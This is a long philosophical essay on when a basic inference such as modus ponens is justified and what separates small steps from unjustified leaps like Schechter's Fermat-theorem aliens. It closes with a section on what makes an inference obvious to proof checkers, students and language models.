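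Boghossian suggests that taking the premises to support the conclusion means following a rule. This fits the pupil's case, because people can follow a rule that they can't state. But following a rule seems to require inference as well. Someone whose policy is to answer every email at once has to notice that an email has arrived and conclude that the policy applies. If every inference requires following a rule, and following a rule always requires an inference, nobody can ever begin to infer. Unconscious processes would face the same regress. Boghossian ends by treating rule-following as primitive, meaning that we can't analyse it in terms of anything else. That stops the regress, but it leaves rule-following unexplained, when rule-following was supposed to explain the pupil's inference.

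### Dropping the condition or reinterpreting it

Wright (2013), in his *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, thinks the regress is a reason to give up the Taking Condition. He argues that if what the pupil takes to be true is general, for example that all inferences of this kind are fine, she needs a further inference to apply it to 738. If it is about this inference alone, she needs a new taking for each of the countless inferences she can make, and she would have to derive these takings from something general.

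The only escape Wright sees is that the taking might guide the thinker without her inferring anything from it. But then at least one rational move in her thinking happens without any taking, and he sees no reason why the inference itself couldn't be such a move. The argument is strong because it applies whether the taking is a belief, an intuition or an unconscious state.

Wright still has to distinguish inference from association. His "Simple Proposal" is that a person infers a conclusion when she accepts the premises and, for that reason, moves to accept the conclusion. He compares this with action. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen for those reasons, without also having to judge that they are good reasons. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Wright admits that he can't say what it is to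 act for one reason rather than another.

On this proposal, the pupil clearly infers, and her silence is no more surprising than the dog's. The person in the Fermat case may also be inferring, since "n is greater than 2" may be their reason for the conclusion. The Simple Proposal explains what inferring is, but not when it is justified.

Pavese also counts Rosa among the defenders of blind inference, and Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily get by inferring. Much of the case for blind inference is an argument by elimination. If every version of the taking either restarts the regress or explains nothing, people must be able to infer without it. This argument depends on having considered all the alternatives, and two of them need closer examination.

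Pavese holds that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a presupposition built into the structure of reasoning. Part of her evidence is the word "therefore". Someone who says "Mary is English; therefore, she is brave" conveys that Mary's bravery follows from her being English, without asserting that it does. Hlobil noticed in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* that it is odd to say "P; therefore, C; but the inference from P to C is not a good one". Pavese explains this as the general oddity of denying what one has just presupposed.

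According to Pavese, the pupil presupposes that her conclusion follows, and we shouldn't expect her to have an argument for that presupposition. But the person who makes the Fermat inference presupposes something similar, so we need to know why only the pupil's presupposition is justified. Pavese leaves it to others to explain how speakers know that instances of modus ponens hold.

Marcus, in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, tries to explain it by what people understand. He begins with contradictions. A distracted professor may pack her children's lunches for school while fuming that the school is closed. She holds these contradictory beliefs only because she isn't thinking of them together. Once she does, she can't go on believing both, because anyone who understands a claim knows that it excludes its negation.

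Marcus thinks inference works in the same way. Part of understanding "if" is knowing that when an "if" sentence and its first half are true, its second half is true too. So a pupil who has both premises in mind together can't avoid believing that 738 is divisible by 3. She doesn't need a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, because taking them to support it is already part of understanding them. Her silence shows only that she can't put what she understands into words.

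This account also explains why the Fermat inference is different, since an ordinary understanding of "n is greater than 2" doesn't include Fermat's Last Theorem. Marcus discusses a smaller example from Elijah Chudnoff, in which a cone and a cylinder have the same base and height. Anyone who understands the words can see that the cylinder has the greater volume, but seeing that it has exactly three times the volume takes more geometry. Marcus says that a person who understands the shapes better can draw the second conclusion without any extra premise.

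### Entitlement and the possibility that there is nothing to know

Wright has also developed an account of why people may trust basic principles without evidence. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wright (2014) describes entitlement as a warrant that doesn't depend on evidence. He begins with Wittgenstein's remark that our questions and doubts turn on certain propositions that we don't doubt, as a door turns on its hinges. Boghossian uses "entitlement" and "justification" interchangeably in *Blind Reasoning*, but Graham and Pedersen, in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, trace a narrower notion of entitlement to Tyler Burge and Wright, who both distinguish it from justification.

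The central idea comes from Wright's half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004). A claim is a presupposition of an inquiry if doubting it beforehand would commit a person to doubting that the inquiry was worthwhile or that they could carry it out properly. Roughly, a person is entitled to trust such a claim if there is no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The claim that modus ponens preserves truth is a natural candidate for this entitlement, so the pupil could be entitled to rely on the rule in her arithmetic.

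*Entitlement and rationality* (2007) examines several defenses of the claim that entitlement can make it epistemically rational to accept something, and finds that none succeeds. The claim is hard to defend because if an inquiry can't proceed without an assumption, that is a practical reason to make the assumption, but it hardly shows that the assumption is true.

In *Logical Non-Cognitivism*, Wright takes seriously a more radical possibility, that there is strictly speaking no knowledge that the basic principles of logic are valid. He does so because the obvious ways of explaining such knowledge fail. One is the rule-circular proof. Another is W. V. Quine's view that we know logic as we know physics, through the success of the theories that use it. Wright objects that scientists can't learn anything from a failed prediction unless they already know that the theory implies the prediction.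 This judgement about what follows from what is often new, so past success can't have supported it.

If Wright's non-cognitivist view is correct, the pupil's silence doesn't reveal any ignorance, because there is no fact about modus ponens that she has failed to learn. Wright's own discussion shows a difficulty with this view. Logicians want to tell people how they ought to reason, not just describe how they do. We usually suppose logicians can do this because people know some simple truths about validity. Someone who denies that people have this knowledge needs another explanation of why modus ponens is better than a fallacy.

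Martin's book *The Epistemology of Logic* (2025) argues that philosophers have often confused the justification of logical theories with the justification of ordinary reasoning. Martin compares this to confusing how we know the axioms of arithmetic with what it takes to count accurately. He distinguishes five levels of logical justification, from being able to make logical inferences reliably to being justified in endorsing a whole logic, and argues that meeting the conditions for one level isn't enough for the next. He thinks logicians justify their theories much as scientists do, by their predictions, explanatory power and fit with other well-supported views, and that nobody has direct access to the laws of logic.

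The distinction helps explain why our pupil can't answer her teacher's question, since she is at the lowest level and the question belongs to a higher one. But Martin's book is mostly about the higher levels, and reliability alone doesn't explain what is wrong with the Fermat inference.

### A pupil with a larger rule

None of these philosophers says how large a basic inference may be. Almost all their examples are either as small as modus ponens or as large as Fermat's Last Theorem, and most disputed steps in a written solution lie in between.

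Suppose another pupil notices that the digits of 738 add up to 18 and concludes at once that 738 is divisible by 9. She does this with every number she meets, always correctly, but cannot say why the inference is sound. Her rule is truth-preserving, but its proof takes several lines. The externalist accepts her inference, but also accepts the Fermat inference. The internalist asks whether she can see that the conclusion follows, but does not say how much a person can see at once. On Wright's Simple Proposal she infers for a reason, and on Pavese's view she presupposes that her conclusion follows, but neither point settles whether she is justified.

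Marcus comes closest to an answer, since he could ask whether the digit rule is part of what she understands about numbers. But he has no general test for how much understanding a person needs to count as believing a claim. He also mentions a limit on how many beliefs a person can hold in mind together, but his argument doesn't require him to say what the limit is.

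## What separates a small step from an unjustified leap

Philosophers who write about basic inference mostly want to explain why modus ponens is acceptable, and they mention Fermat's Last Theorem only to raise a problem for a rival account. Schechter's main question in *Small Steps and Great Leaps in Thought* is why people may use modus ponens without any argument for it but may not use the theorem in the same way.

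### Aliens who find the theorem obvious

In his story, friendly aliens land and ask to see what humans have accomplished. They admire the buildings, the physics and the music, but they can't see why Wiles needed such a long proof. Their own has four lines:

1. Let x, y, z and n be positive whole numbers, with n greater than 2.
2. Then xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ.
3. So if any four numbers are as line 1 describes, the inequality in line 2 holds for them.
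4. So the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution of that kind.

Lines 3 and 4 are routine. Line 2 uses a rule of inference that Schechter calls FLT, which goes directly from the description of the numbers to the inequality. Given 13, 16, 17 and 5, the aliens immediately conclude that 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵. They are right, but a rough estimate couldn't show it, because the two sides are 1,419,869 and 1,419,857.

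Schechter stipulates that the aliens don't reach the theorem by rapid calculation. He finds examples about the digits of π less helpful, because if a person always got the digits right, we would be tempted to imagine a hidden mechanism working them out. The aliens otherwise reason as humans do, including by modus ponens. FLT is truth-preserving and as basic for them as modus ponens is for us, yet their belief in the theorem doesn't seem justified.

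The fault seems to lie in the inference itself. Suppose someone believes, for no good reason, that it will rain and that the match will be off if it rains, and infers that the match will be off. They made a mistake in forming the premises but not in drawing the conclusion. An alien who believes, for no good reason, that n is greater than 2 makes a second mistake if it then uses Fermat's Last Theorem to draw a conclusion from that belief.

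Boghossian tied being justified closely to being blameless, but Schechter's *Internalism and Entitlement to Rules and Methods* separates the two. A person who reasons badly about a trivial matter because an important one is distracting them has an excuse, but their belief is still unjustified. The aliens may be in a similar position. It would be harsh to blame them, since they have never known another way of thinking about powers, but that doesn't make FLT a responsible rule.

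In *Default reasonableness and the mathoids*, Berry (2012) raises almost the same puzzle about modified human beings. Someone alters a group of first-graders so that some true theorems, including Fermat's, seem as obvious to them as 0 + 1 = 1 seems to us. These "mathoids" grow up in a colony where nobody tells them what happened. Ordinary mathematicians also skip inferences, but they can usually supply the missing argument when challenged, which the mathoids can't do. In the terms used earlier, the mathematician leaves a gap in a text, while the mathoid makes a leap, or at least seems to. Berry ends up doubting that this impression reveals anything deep.

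### Differences that fail to separate the rules

The distinguishing feature must be one that modus ponens has and FLT lacks, and it must matter to responsible thinking. Many natural suggestions fail because the aliens, or creatures like them, could have the feature too.

Reliability is the clearest example, since neither rule can lead from truth to falsehood. Berry adds that if true, reliable and coherent beliefs needed no other support, people could know far more without evidence than we normally allow. Suppose engineers designed "doctoroids" to find true claims of medicine and chemistry compelling, to save six years of training. When doctoroids wonder how smoking affects people, they immediately believe that it causes cancer, though they have never seen or heard of any experiments. Their beliefs are true, coherent and reliably produced, but few people would say that they know smoking causes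 cancer in the way we know that 0 + 1 = 1.

If people are justified in using modus ponens because nobody can be irresponsible for doing what they can't avoid, then any rule is justified for a thinker who can't help using it, including rules of wishful thinking. The aliens might be just as unable to stop using FLT, in which case they would be justified too.

Others appeal to a feeling of obviousness or compulsion. Schechter doubts that such a feeling usually accompanies reasoning, although he grants that it can occur when someone reflects carefully on a simple inference. Shea disagrees in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*. He cites psychological research on feelings that monitor other mental processes, such as confidence, and argues that a feeling of this kind plausibly accompanies inferences too. Even if he is right about people, the feeling can't separate the two rules, because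 the aliens could feel the same way about FLT. It could still help explain what makes something an inference.

Boghossian complains that nobody has explained BonJour's direct insight into validity, but the idea has two other problems. People are constantly in physical contact with elementary particles without this giving them reason to believe anything about particles, so contact with validity might not justify anything either. And if humans can have contact with the validity of modus ponens, nothing obvious prevents the aliens from having contact with the validity of FLT.

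An evolutionary account fares no better. On this view, a rule is justified if it belongs to a mental mechanism that evolved to help creatures find the truth. The aliens could have evolved such a mechanism for FLT. Schechter also imagines a civilisation of creatures like us that a bolt of lightning created from swamp gas a century ago. They have no evolutionary history, but they seem as justified as we are in using modus ponens.

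Berry considers whether justification requires thinkers to be able to explain how their mathematical intuitions came to be correct. If they need the explanation now, almost nobody is justified in believing that 0 + 1 = 1, because philosophers still disagree about how people have access to mathematical facts. If they only need to be able to discover one some day, the mathoids meet the requirement too, since they could find out who altered them. Berry also considers limiting basic assumptions to those that any thinker must accept. This would exclude Fermat's Last Theorem, but also far too many other assumptions. Someone can accept basic logic without believing in numbers, and some logicians reject the principle that every claim is either true or false.

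### Counting the rules in a proof

Logic may look more promising because it offers a way to measure the size of a step. Perhaps a basic inference is justified when its conclusion follows directly from the premises, rather than only indirectly.

Dogramaci (2012), in *Intuitions for inferences*, explains why this is hard to make work. He asks why he can immediately infer some consequences of what he believes but not others. He believes that all dolphins are mammals and that all mammals are born live, so as soon as he considers whether dolphins are born live, he can infer that they are. He can't immediately infer whether the first ten digits of π include more odd digits than even ones, although the answer also follows from what he knows. He first has to work out the digits. (Seven are odd.)

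Textbook logic draws the line differently. In some proof systems, a principle that most people find far from obvious is an axiom. In systems meant to resemble ordinary reasoning, the dolphin inference takes about nine or ten lines because it isn't one of the dozen or so primitive rules. Limiting the number of lines wouldn't work either. Anyone who knows set theory can immediately infer the pigeonhole principle (if there are more items than boxes, some box holds at least two), but even its shortest proof from the axioms is moderately long. The contradiction in the idea that every description picks out a set takes only a few lines to derive, yet most people don't see it until someone shows them Russell's paradox.

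Dogramaci adds that people differ in what they can immediately infer, even when they know the same things. Ramanujan might have immediately seen something about π that others have to calculate. Facts about which sentences follow from which are the same for everybody, so they can't explain this difference.

Schechter has another objection, which would apply even if logicians agreed on which entailments are direct. Some laws of physics are more fundamental than others, but nobody is justified in believing a law without evidence merely because it is fundamental. It is unclear why being fundamental should justify a step in logic when it doesn't justify a belief in physics.

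One could stop looking for what the good rules have in common and accept a bare list of permitted rules. Boghossian rejected this option, but the philosopher Paul Horwich takes it seriously. Schechter finds it hard to accept, partly because the good rules all seem to allow only short steps. That is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't strong evidence that the rules share a real feature, since "short" may just be our word for the inferences we accept.

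### Rules that belong to concepts

Boghossian was one of many philosophers who tried to justify modus ponens through the concept "if". Being unmarried seems to be part of the concept of a bachelor, and perhaps that is why nobody needs evidence that all bachelors are unmarried. Similarly, modus ponens may be part of the concept "if", so that anyone who has the concept is justified in using the rule. Fermat's Last Theorem is not part of the concept of a number, or of any other ordinary concept, so the aliens can't claim the same justification.

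This view needs an account of what it takes to have a concept, and being able to think with the concept can't be enough. A person who overhears the words "Lie group" can think about Lie groups, if only to wonder what they are, without knowing any rule for them. Defenders therefore require mastery of the concept. But Timothy Williamson points out that the logician Vann McGee has surely mastered the concept "if", and McGee doesn't accept modus ponens in full generality. He thinks it fails for some "if" sentences whose second half is another "if" sentence. Even if he is wrong, a mistaken theory about conditionals doesn't show that he lacks the concept.

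Schechter concentrates on a different weakness. Even where a rule clearly belongs to a concept, having the concept doesn't always justify using the rule. Michael Dummett's example is "boche", an insulting word that French soldiers used for Germans in the First World War. Two rules seem to go with it:

- From "he is German", infer "he is a boche".
- From "he is a boche", infer "he is brutish and uncivilised".

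A soldier who had the concept "boche" could use its rules to conclude that any German he met was brutish, but he would not be justified. One could reply that no genuine concept corresponds to the word. Berry notes that Christopher Peacocke's theory has this result, since nothing that "boche" could stand for would make both inferences truth-preserving. But Schechter also gives examples from science. The concept of phlogiston includes the claim that burning things release a substance, and the concept of caloric includes the claim that heat is a fluid. Chemists may have had good theoretical reasons for using these concepts, but they needed such reasons, because merely having the concepts didn't justify them.

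A natural repair is to allow only well-behaved concepts. Dummett called such concepts harmonious, and the most promising way to define harmony for this purpose is that the concept adds nothing to what people could already infer about everything else. Suppose S is the set of rules that people use already and R is the set of rules for a new concept C. Adding R is conservative if

$$\Gamma \vdash_{S+R} A \quad\text{only if}\quad \Gamma \vdash_{S} A$$

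for all premises Γ and conclusions A that don't contain C, where ⊢ means that the rules allow one to derive A from Γ. The rules for "boche" fail this test, because together they lead from "he is German" to "he is brutish", and neither of those sentences contains the word.

The test has some technical trouble. One example is Peirce's Law, which is

$$((P \to Q) \to P) \to P.$$

Modus ponens and conditional proof aren't enough to derive some formulas that contain only "if", but you can derive them after adding the standard rules for "not". So "not" isn't conservative over "if", although most people regard it as a perfectly good concept. Schechter thinks defenders of the conservativeness standard could accept this by saying conservative rules are always acceptable but some other rules are too.

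A worse problem is that FLT counts as harmless. It licenses no conclusion that ordinary mathematics doesn't already license, which is part of what Wiles showed. Schechter argues that a better definition of harmlessness wouldn't help. If the inferences from A to B and from B to C can't lead anyone astray, neither can an inference directly from A to C. A leap that skips over many small, harmless inferences is therefore harmless too.

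The point applies to any feature that a chain of inferences inherits from its steps. Wiles's proof connects the axioms to the theorem by a long chain of small inferences, so if every small inference has such a feature, the aliens' rule has it too. Truth preservation and being conservative are both inherited features. Whatever makes an inference small enough must therefore be a feature that a chain of many small inferences can lack.

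Berry shows that the concept-based view can allow Fermat's Last Theorem to be built into a concept and assumed without proof. She defines "schnumbers" by three claims: they satisfy the usual axioms of arithmetic, no shorter initial part of the series satisfies those axioms, and Fermat's Last Theorem is true of them. Since the theorem is true, the definition is coherent, and the schnumbers have exactly the same structure as the ordinary numbers. Someone who has the concept and may assume whatever belongs to it can therefore prove the theorem about ordinary numbers in a few lines.

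The definition contains a redundant claim, because the theorem already follows from the axioms. If someone objects to this, Berry can remove the redundancy by replacing the claim about the axioms with "if Fermat's Last Theorem is true of the schnumbers, they satisfy the axioms". The short proof still works after this change.

### Rules that thinkers can't do without

Schechter suggests that the relevant feature of "if" is its importance. People could manage without the concept of phlogiston, but it is hard to see how they could plan or explain anything without "if". A chain of inferences need not have this importance, even when each inference in it does. Each step in a long proof may use a rule that people can't do without, but they can do without a rule that jumps from the beginning to the end, because they can work through the steps instead.

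Schechter had already worked out a view of this kind with David Enoch. *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* begins with a parable from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A blind man lost in the mountains finds a trail with his stick. He has no idea whether it leads to safety or over a cliff, but he acts responsibly in following it, because if there is any way out, it is along the trail.

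In their view, reason requires people to engage in some projects, such as explaining the world around them, planning for the future, deciding what to do and evaluating their own thinking. A person may use a method as basic if two conditions hold for such a project:

- The person can succeed in the project by using the method.
- The person can't succeed in the project if the method is ineffective.

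Modus ponens meets these conditions because people have to plan for contingencies. Someone who plans to walk if the bus is late needs the concept "if" to form the plan. When the bus is late, she needs modus ponens to conclude from the plan that it is time to walk. The fallacy of affirming the consequent, which goes from "if P then Q" and "Q" to "P", is no use to her. It would let her infer from her walking that the bus was late.

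In the later paper Schechter refines the account by testing it on some strange rules:

- MP+: from P and "if P then Q", infer Q and also that FLT is truth-preserving.
- MP−: from P, "if P then Q" and "FLT is truth-preserving", infer Q.
- MP*: from P and "if P then Q", infer Q, unless Q is about narwhals.

MP+ does everything that modus ponens does, so it is at least as useful, but it contains a leap. Schechter therefore requires a good rule to be useful without involving more commitments than its purpose requires. MP+ fails this requirement because it involves an extra commitment.

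MP− looks modest because it requires an additional premise, but a thinker who had it instead of modus ponens could hardly reason without FLT, which would make FLT extremely important to them. To such a thinker, we would seem to be leaping, since we reach Q without checking that FLT is truth-preserving. To avoid this result, Schechter compares whole packages of rules. Modus ponens alone is preferable on this comparison because it involves fewer commitments than MP− and FLT together.

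MP*, which is modus ponens with an exception for narwhals, creates the opposite difficulty. It is slightly more modest than modus ponens and almost as useful, so modus ponens seems too strong by comparison. Schechter answers that the exception is ad hoc, and that a good package balances modesty against arbitrariness. He admits that he still has to explain what makes a rule ad hoc and why this should affect responsibility.

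Schechter also has to exclude bribery. Suppose a tobacco company will fund someone's research if that person always infers that tobacco products are harmless. Following this rule would help the researcher explain the world, but it wouldn't be epistemically responsible. So the thinker has to succeed by using the rule, not merely because of how someone else responds to its use. Finally, logicians can build the same logic from "and" and "not", from "if" and "not", or from a single connective, so no particular set of connectives is strictly indispensable. Schechter allows any set that is modest enough and not ad hoc.

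The size of an inference depends on the agent and the world as well as on the premises and conclusion, so an observer can't tell how large an inference is just from reading it. For example, creatures that couldn't plan might have no duty to plan, so the rules needed for planning might not be justified for them. In a world where mystical contemplation instantly gave people true explanations, contemplation might be a responsible method.

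For Schechter, the aliens' inference counts as large because it uses a rule they don't need. This also reverses the usual explanation, which is that the aliens are irresponsible because their inference is so large. If he is right, nobody could decide whether an inference was justified by first measuring its size.

### Whether usefulness can make an inference responsible

The blind man is justified in following the trail, but not in believing that it leads to safety. The obvious objection to the indispensability account is that it confuses these two kinds of justification. Wright's account of entitlement faced a similar worry about practical reasons.

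Enoch and Schechter reply that philosophers use the account to explain why the woman at the bus stop needs no argument for modus ponens. She doesn't herself reason that modus ponens must be sound because she needs it. They also point out that the account covers only basic methods that are indispensable to a rationally required project. The blind man's belief in his survival doesn't qualify, because he can follow the trail without it and because survival isn't rationally required of everyone. They add that success in these projects has some connection with truth, since nobody whose beliefs are wildly wrong counts as explaining the world.

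These replies deal well with bribes and threats, but they don't fully explain why a need should produce epistemic responsibility. If reason requires someone to explain the world, and only one method could work, it seems right that they should try it. But the account also needs the further claim that they should believe the method's results. A person probably can't try to explain anything without forming beliefs. Even so, believing something because there is no alternative looks more like making the best of a bad situation than having a justified belief.

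The account also has trouble with people who don't know which methods they need. Schechter objects that a rule's reliability, meaning its tendency to preserve truth, has no intuitive connection with whether using it is responsible. A critic could say the same about a rule's indispensability, since the thinker may be just as unaware of it. Enoch and Schechter discuss a person whose inner life is exactly like yours but whom an evil demon constantly deceives. Inference to the best explanation, the method of believing whatever best explains the evidence, may be useless to this person. The account then seems to imply that you may use the method and this person may not, although neither of you can tell the difference. Enoch and Schechter accept that this is uncomfortable but argue that every plausible theory has to accept something similar.

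That defence is fair, but it reduces the indispensability account's advantage over reliability. The account still clearly does better at separating modus ponens from FLT, but the two papers only give conditions that are enough to justify a basic rule. To show that the aliens are unjustified, one also needs to say that nothing else could justify FLT. Enoch and Schechter suggest that their conditions may also be necessary, but they don't argue for it.

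### Short cuts that seem harmless

The account may also exclude too much. On this account, an inference like FLT is a leap because people can do without it by taking a longer route. But anyone who can infer in one step that dolphins are born live could also reach that conclusion through the nine or ten lines of a textbook proof, so this inference would be a leap too, even though almost everybody accepts it.

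Schechter could say that the dolphin inference isn't basic, and that people make the smaller inferences too quickly to notice. But Dogramaci denies that he needs to draw any intermediate conclusions, and a theory of responsibility shouldn't have to depend on unconscious ones. A better reply is that some short cuts are indispensable because people have limited time and memory, and could do little planning if they had to spell out every step. This reply fits the idea that step size depends on the agent. But it makes the boundary vague, because many large short cuts are practically indispensable for a busy mathematician too.

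The pupil who concludes that 738 is divisible by 9 because its digits add up to 18 could divide instead, so she doesn't need her rule, and on a strict reading she makes a leap. If she has to sort thousands of numbers by a deadline, she may need it. It seems odd that a deadline could turn her leap into a justified inference. Schechter would presumably answer that reason doesn't require her to sort numbers, but then the account explains little about most of the inferences in ordinary mathematics.

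It is also hard to say what makes a package of rules modest. Schechter grants, when he rejects the test of harmlessness, that adding FLT to our rules doesn't let anyone reach a conclusion the other rules can't. So in one sense FLT brings no new commitment. He must mean that it adds to what the thinker relies on without support. A person who derives the theorem relies only on the rules in the proof, while an alien who accepts it without proof relies on those rules and separately on FLT. The distinction is sensible, but Schechter doesn't define "minimal", and more work is needed to say how many unsupported rules are too many.

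Berry criticises the earlier version of the account. If learning mathematics is among the projects that reason requires, the mathoids can succeed in it with their methods, and they can prove exactly what ordinary people can. So they meet the two conditions whenever we do. Schechter can answer this with his demand for a minimal package, provided he can explain what a minimal package is.

Berry also criticizes the claim that if inference to the best explanation fails, so does every other method. She imagines a world where everything more than five feet away from you is pea soup, which turns into ordinary objects as you approach. Inference to the best explanation would mislead you there, but a variant that assumed the soup was there would succeed. Enoch and Schechter count only possibilities that are fairly close to the actual world, so they could dismiss this one as too remote. Berry replies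 that if only close possibilities matter, it might become acceptable to make the very large leap of assuming the actual laws of physics without evidence, since they hold in all the close possibilities.

### Rules that a community shares

Dogramaci (2013), in *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning*, thinks philosophers will probably never find a deep feature that all good inference rules share. He asks instead why people bother to call some truth-preserving inferences irrational.

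His main example is a rule for inferring Peirce's Law from no premises. The law is true whatever P and Q are. If P is true, the law is true because it is a conditional that ends in P. If P is false, then "if P then Q" is true, so "if (if P then Q), then P" is false. The law is then true because it is a conditional whose first half is false. Most people need something like this argument before they can accept the law. A person who asserts it with nothing in mind to support it seems irrational.

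Suppose a man who reasons in this way joins a team of mathematicians who want to discover as many interesting results as they can. He announces Peirce's Law immediately. The others don't use his rule, so they can either prove the law themselves, in which case he has saved them no time, or believe him without checking and risk believing the next person who announces something false. When everyone on the team uses the same rules, each of them can treat the others' results as their own. Dogramaci thinks words like "irrational" exist to encourage shared rules, by putting pressure on people who use unusual ones.

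The team could check the man's record and trust him if he was always right. But checking takes work, and the others would then be relying on a rule about trusting reliable sources, not on his rule. They could add his rule to their own, but each additional rule is a burden, and once a team's rules are enough to prove everything that follows logically, it may gain little by adding more. This explains why a community would prefer a short list of rules, even if small inferences are no better in themselves. Someone who labels solutions is in a similar position, since a correct line is little help if they have to work out the proof themselves.

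Several different lists of basic inference rules would serve a community equally well if its members could learn any of them. Some complete logical systems, for example, include Peirce's Law as an axiom. Dogramaci concludes that our list is a convention, although our natural psychology determined it. It would be a coincidence if a list determined this way also had some deep feature that justified its rules. He doesn't think this makes rationality relative. When we call modus ponens "rational", the word refers to our own list, and what we say is true of everyone. Aliens with another list might use a word that sounds the same but means something different.

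It is less clear how this applies to people who are alone, since a castaway who will never speak to anyone again can presumably still make an unjustified leap. Dogramaci replies that it is simpler to criticise everyone by the same standard than to exempt people who will never report their beliefs. That explains why we would criticise the castaway, but it doesn't show whether the castaway has done anything wrong independently of our interest in having people conform.

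In *Dogramaci's Deflationism About Rationality*, DeWitt objects to the claim that the choice of list is arbitrary. Given human psychology, some lists coordinate people much better than others. Dogramaci grants this but sets psychology aside to compare the rules themselves. DeWitt sees no good reason to do so. Dogramaci accepts that the feature Enoch and Schechter propose is the sort that could explain why rules are rational, and that feature depends partly on psychology, since it concerns what creatures like us can't do without. So our list might have a unifying feature, which is that it contains exactly the rules that actual humans need for the projects that reason requires of them.

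This shows that Dogramaci's argument isn't conclusive, but it doesn't show that such a list exists. DeWitt also concedes that, on Dogramaci's strict definition, no single feature could unify the rules of humans and Martians. If that is right, there may be one explanation of what makes an inference small for humans and another for Martians, but none that covers all thinkers.

Berry is open to an even more modest view, on which an adequate argument may just be one that starts from claims and uses inferences that a normal human listener would accept. Being knowable without argument would then be like being edible, which is a real property but depends on what human beings can eat. In *External World Skepticism, Confidence and Psychologism about the Problem of Priors*, she takes a partly psychological view of the related question of how confident people should be in various claims before they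 have any evidence.

She leaves other options open. Philosophers could look for a source of mathematical knowledge other than unargued assumptions, although she thinks appeals to coherence or rational insight will meet similar problems. They could also accept that the mathoids know Fermat's Last Theorem, which is less absurd than it first appears if we are reluctant only because their assumptions are so far from ours.

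The views disagree most clearly about a successful mathoid colony, whose members all use the theorem as a basic rule, trust one another's results and never make a mistake with it. On Schechter's view, they are still leaping, because they could do without the rule. Dogramaci would also call their inference irrational, but he would accept that they could have their own word that truly applies to it and is just as useful to them as "rational" is to us. If Berry's suspicion is right, we may call the inference a leap only because we couldn't follow it ourselves.

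## Obviousness relative to a program, a student or a language model

If Berry is right that we call an inference a leap when we couldn't follow it ourselves, the size of an inference depends on who is following it. People who write proof checkers or tutoring software still have to decide which inferences a program will accept without further explanation, and they usually call those inferences "obvious". The word can mean that an inference is easy to find, that it is easy to check once someone has found it, or that it feels certain.

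### Finding, checking and feeling certain

In *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, Taylor uses "obvious" to mean easy to find. He traces the word to the Latin for "in the way" and points out that the way through a foreign airport can be obvious even if you don't know the place well. By his definition, the obvious parts of a proof are those a program can fill in.

An inference can be very hard to find and still easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn *n* complex numbers into *n* new ones. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space near each point, and where the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone nearby. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

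On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) takes its title from his casual post on X. The map F computes three numbers from z₁, z₂ and z₃:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+z_1z_2)^3z_3 + z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2)\\
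F_2 &= z_2 + 3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3 + 3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2)\\
F_3 &= 2z_1 - 3z_1^2z_2 - z_1^3z_3
\end{aligned}$$

A reader has to check two things. The first is that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a short calculation. The second is that F sends two different points to the same place, so that nothing can undo it. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because almost every term vanishes. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product z₁z₂ is −3/2, and the three results are:

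- F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The entry is dated the same day as the announcement.

Finding F was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why brute force was unlikely to work. The determinant of a map like this could have more than a thousand coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them must be zero, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao also says that the construction looks like a "massive miracle" even though verifying it is extremely quick. He gives a more geometric explanation that removes much of the mystery, but he still has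 no completely satisfactory account of one part. So someone can verify a claim without finding it obvious, in the sense of feeling that it had to be true.

Confidence can also be high when a claim is false. Cook (2026) reports in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that he asked Claude, a couple of days after the discovery of a counterexample to a conjecture, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the premise of his question was wrong, because nobody had found a counterexample. Its answer sounded certain, and the correct answer would have taken minutes to check.

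An inference can also be easy to find but hard to check, as the second line of their proof is for Schechter's aliens.

Of the three properties, ease of checking matters most to a labeller in process supervision. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers a thirty-second rule about this. But an inference can be easy to check without being basic. A computer algebra system can confirm in a moment that the determinant of F is −2, yet nobody sees this without working it out.

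### Davis's definition and the Mizar checker

Logicians traditionally wanted each inference in a formal proof to be small enough for a person to grasp in one act of thought. A program that searches for proofs does not need this limit and can use rules that suit machines. The proofs it finds are often hard for people to follow, even though each inference is correct.

In 1981 Martin Davis proposed a definition of an obvious logical inference that a program could apply. Alama (2012), in *Escape to Mizar from ATPs*, states the idea roughly as follows: an inference is obvious if there is a Herbrand proof of the conclusion that uses at most one instance of each premise. A Herbrand proof, named after the logician Jacques Herbrand, replaces general claims with particular instances of them until truth tables can do the rest. Suppose the premises are general claims φ₁ to φₙ and the conclusion is ψ.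 The inference is obvious if one can choose a single instance of each premise, φᵢ(tᵢ), so that

$$\varphi_1(t_1)\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n(t_n)\wedge\neg\psi$$

is contradictory on the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone. Every valid inference in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has a Herbrand proof if it may use enough instances. Davis's definition keeps only the inferences that need very few.

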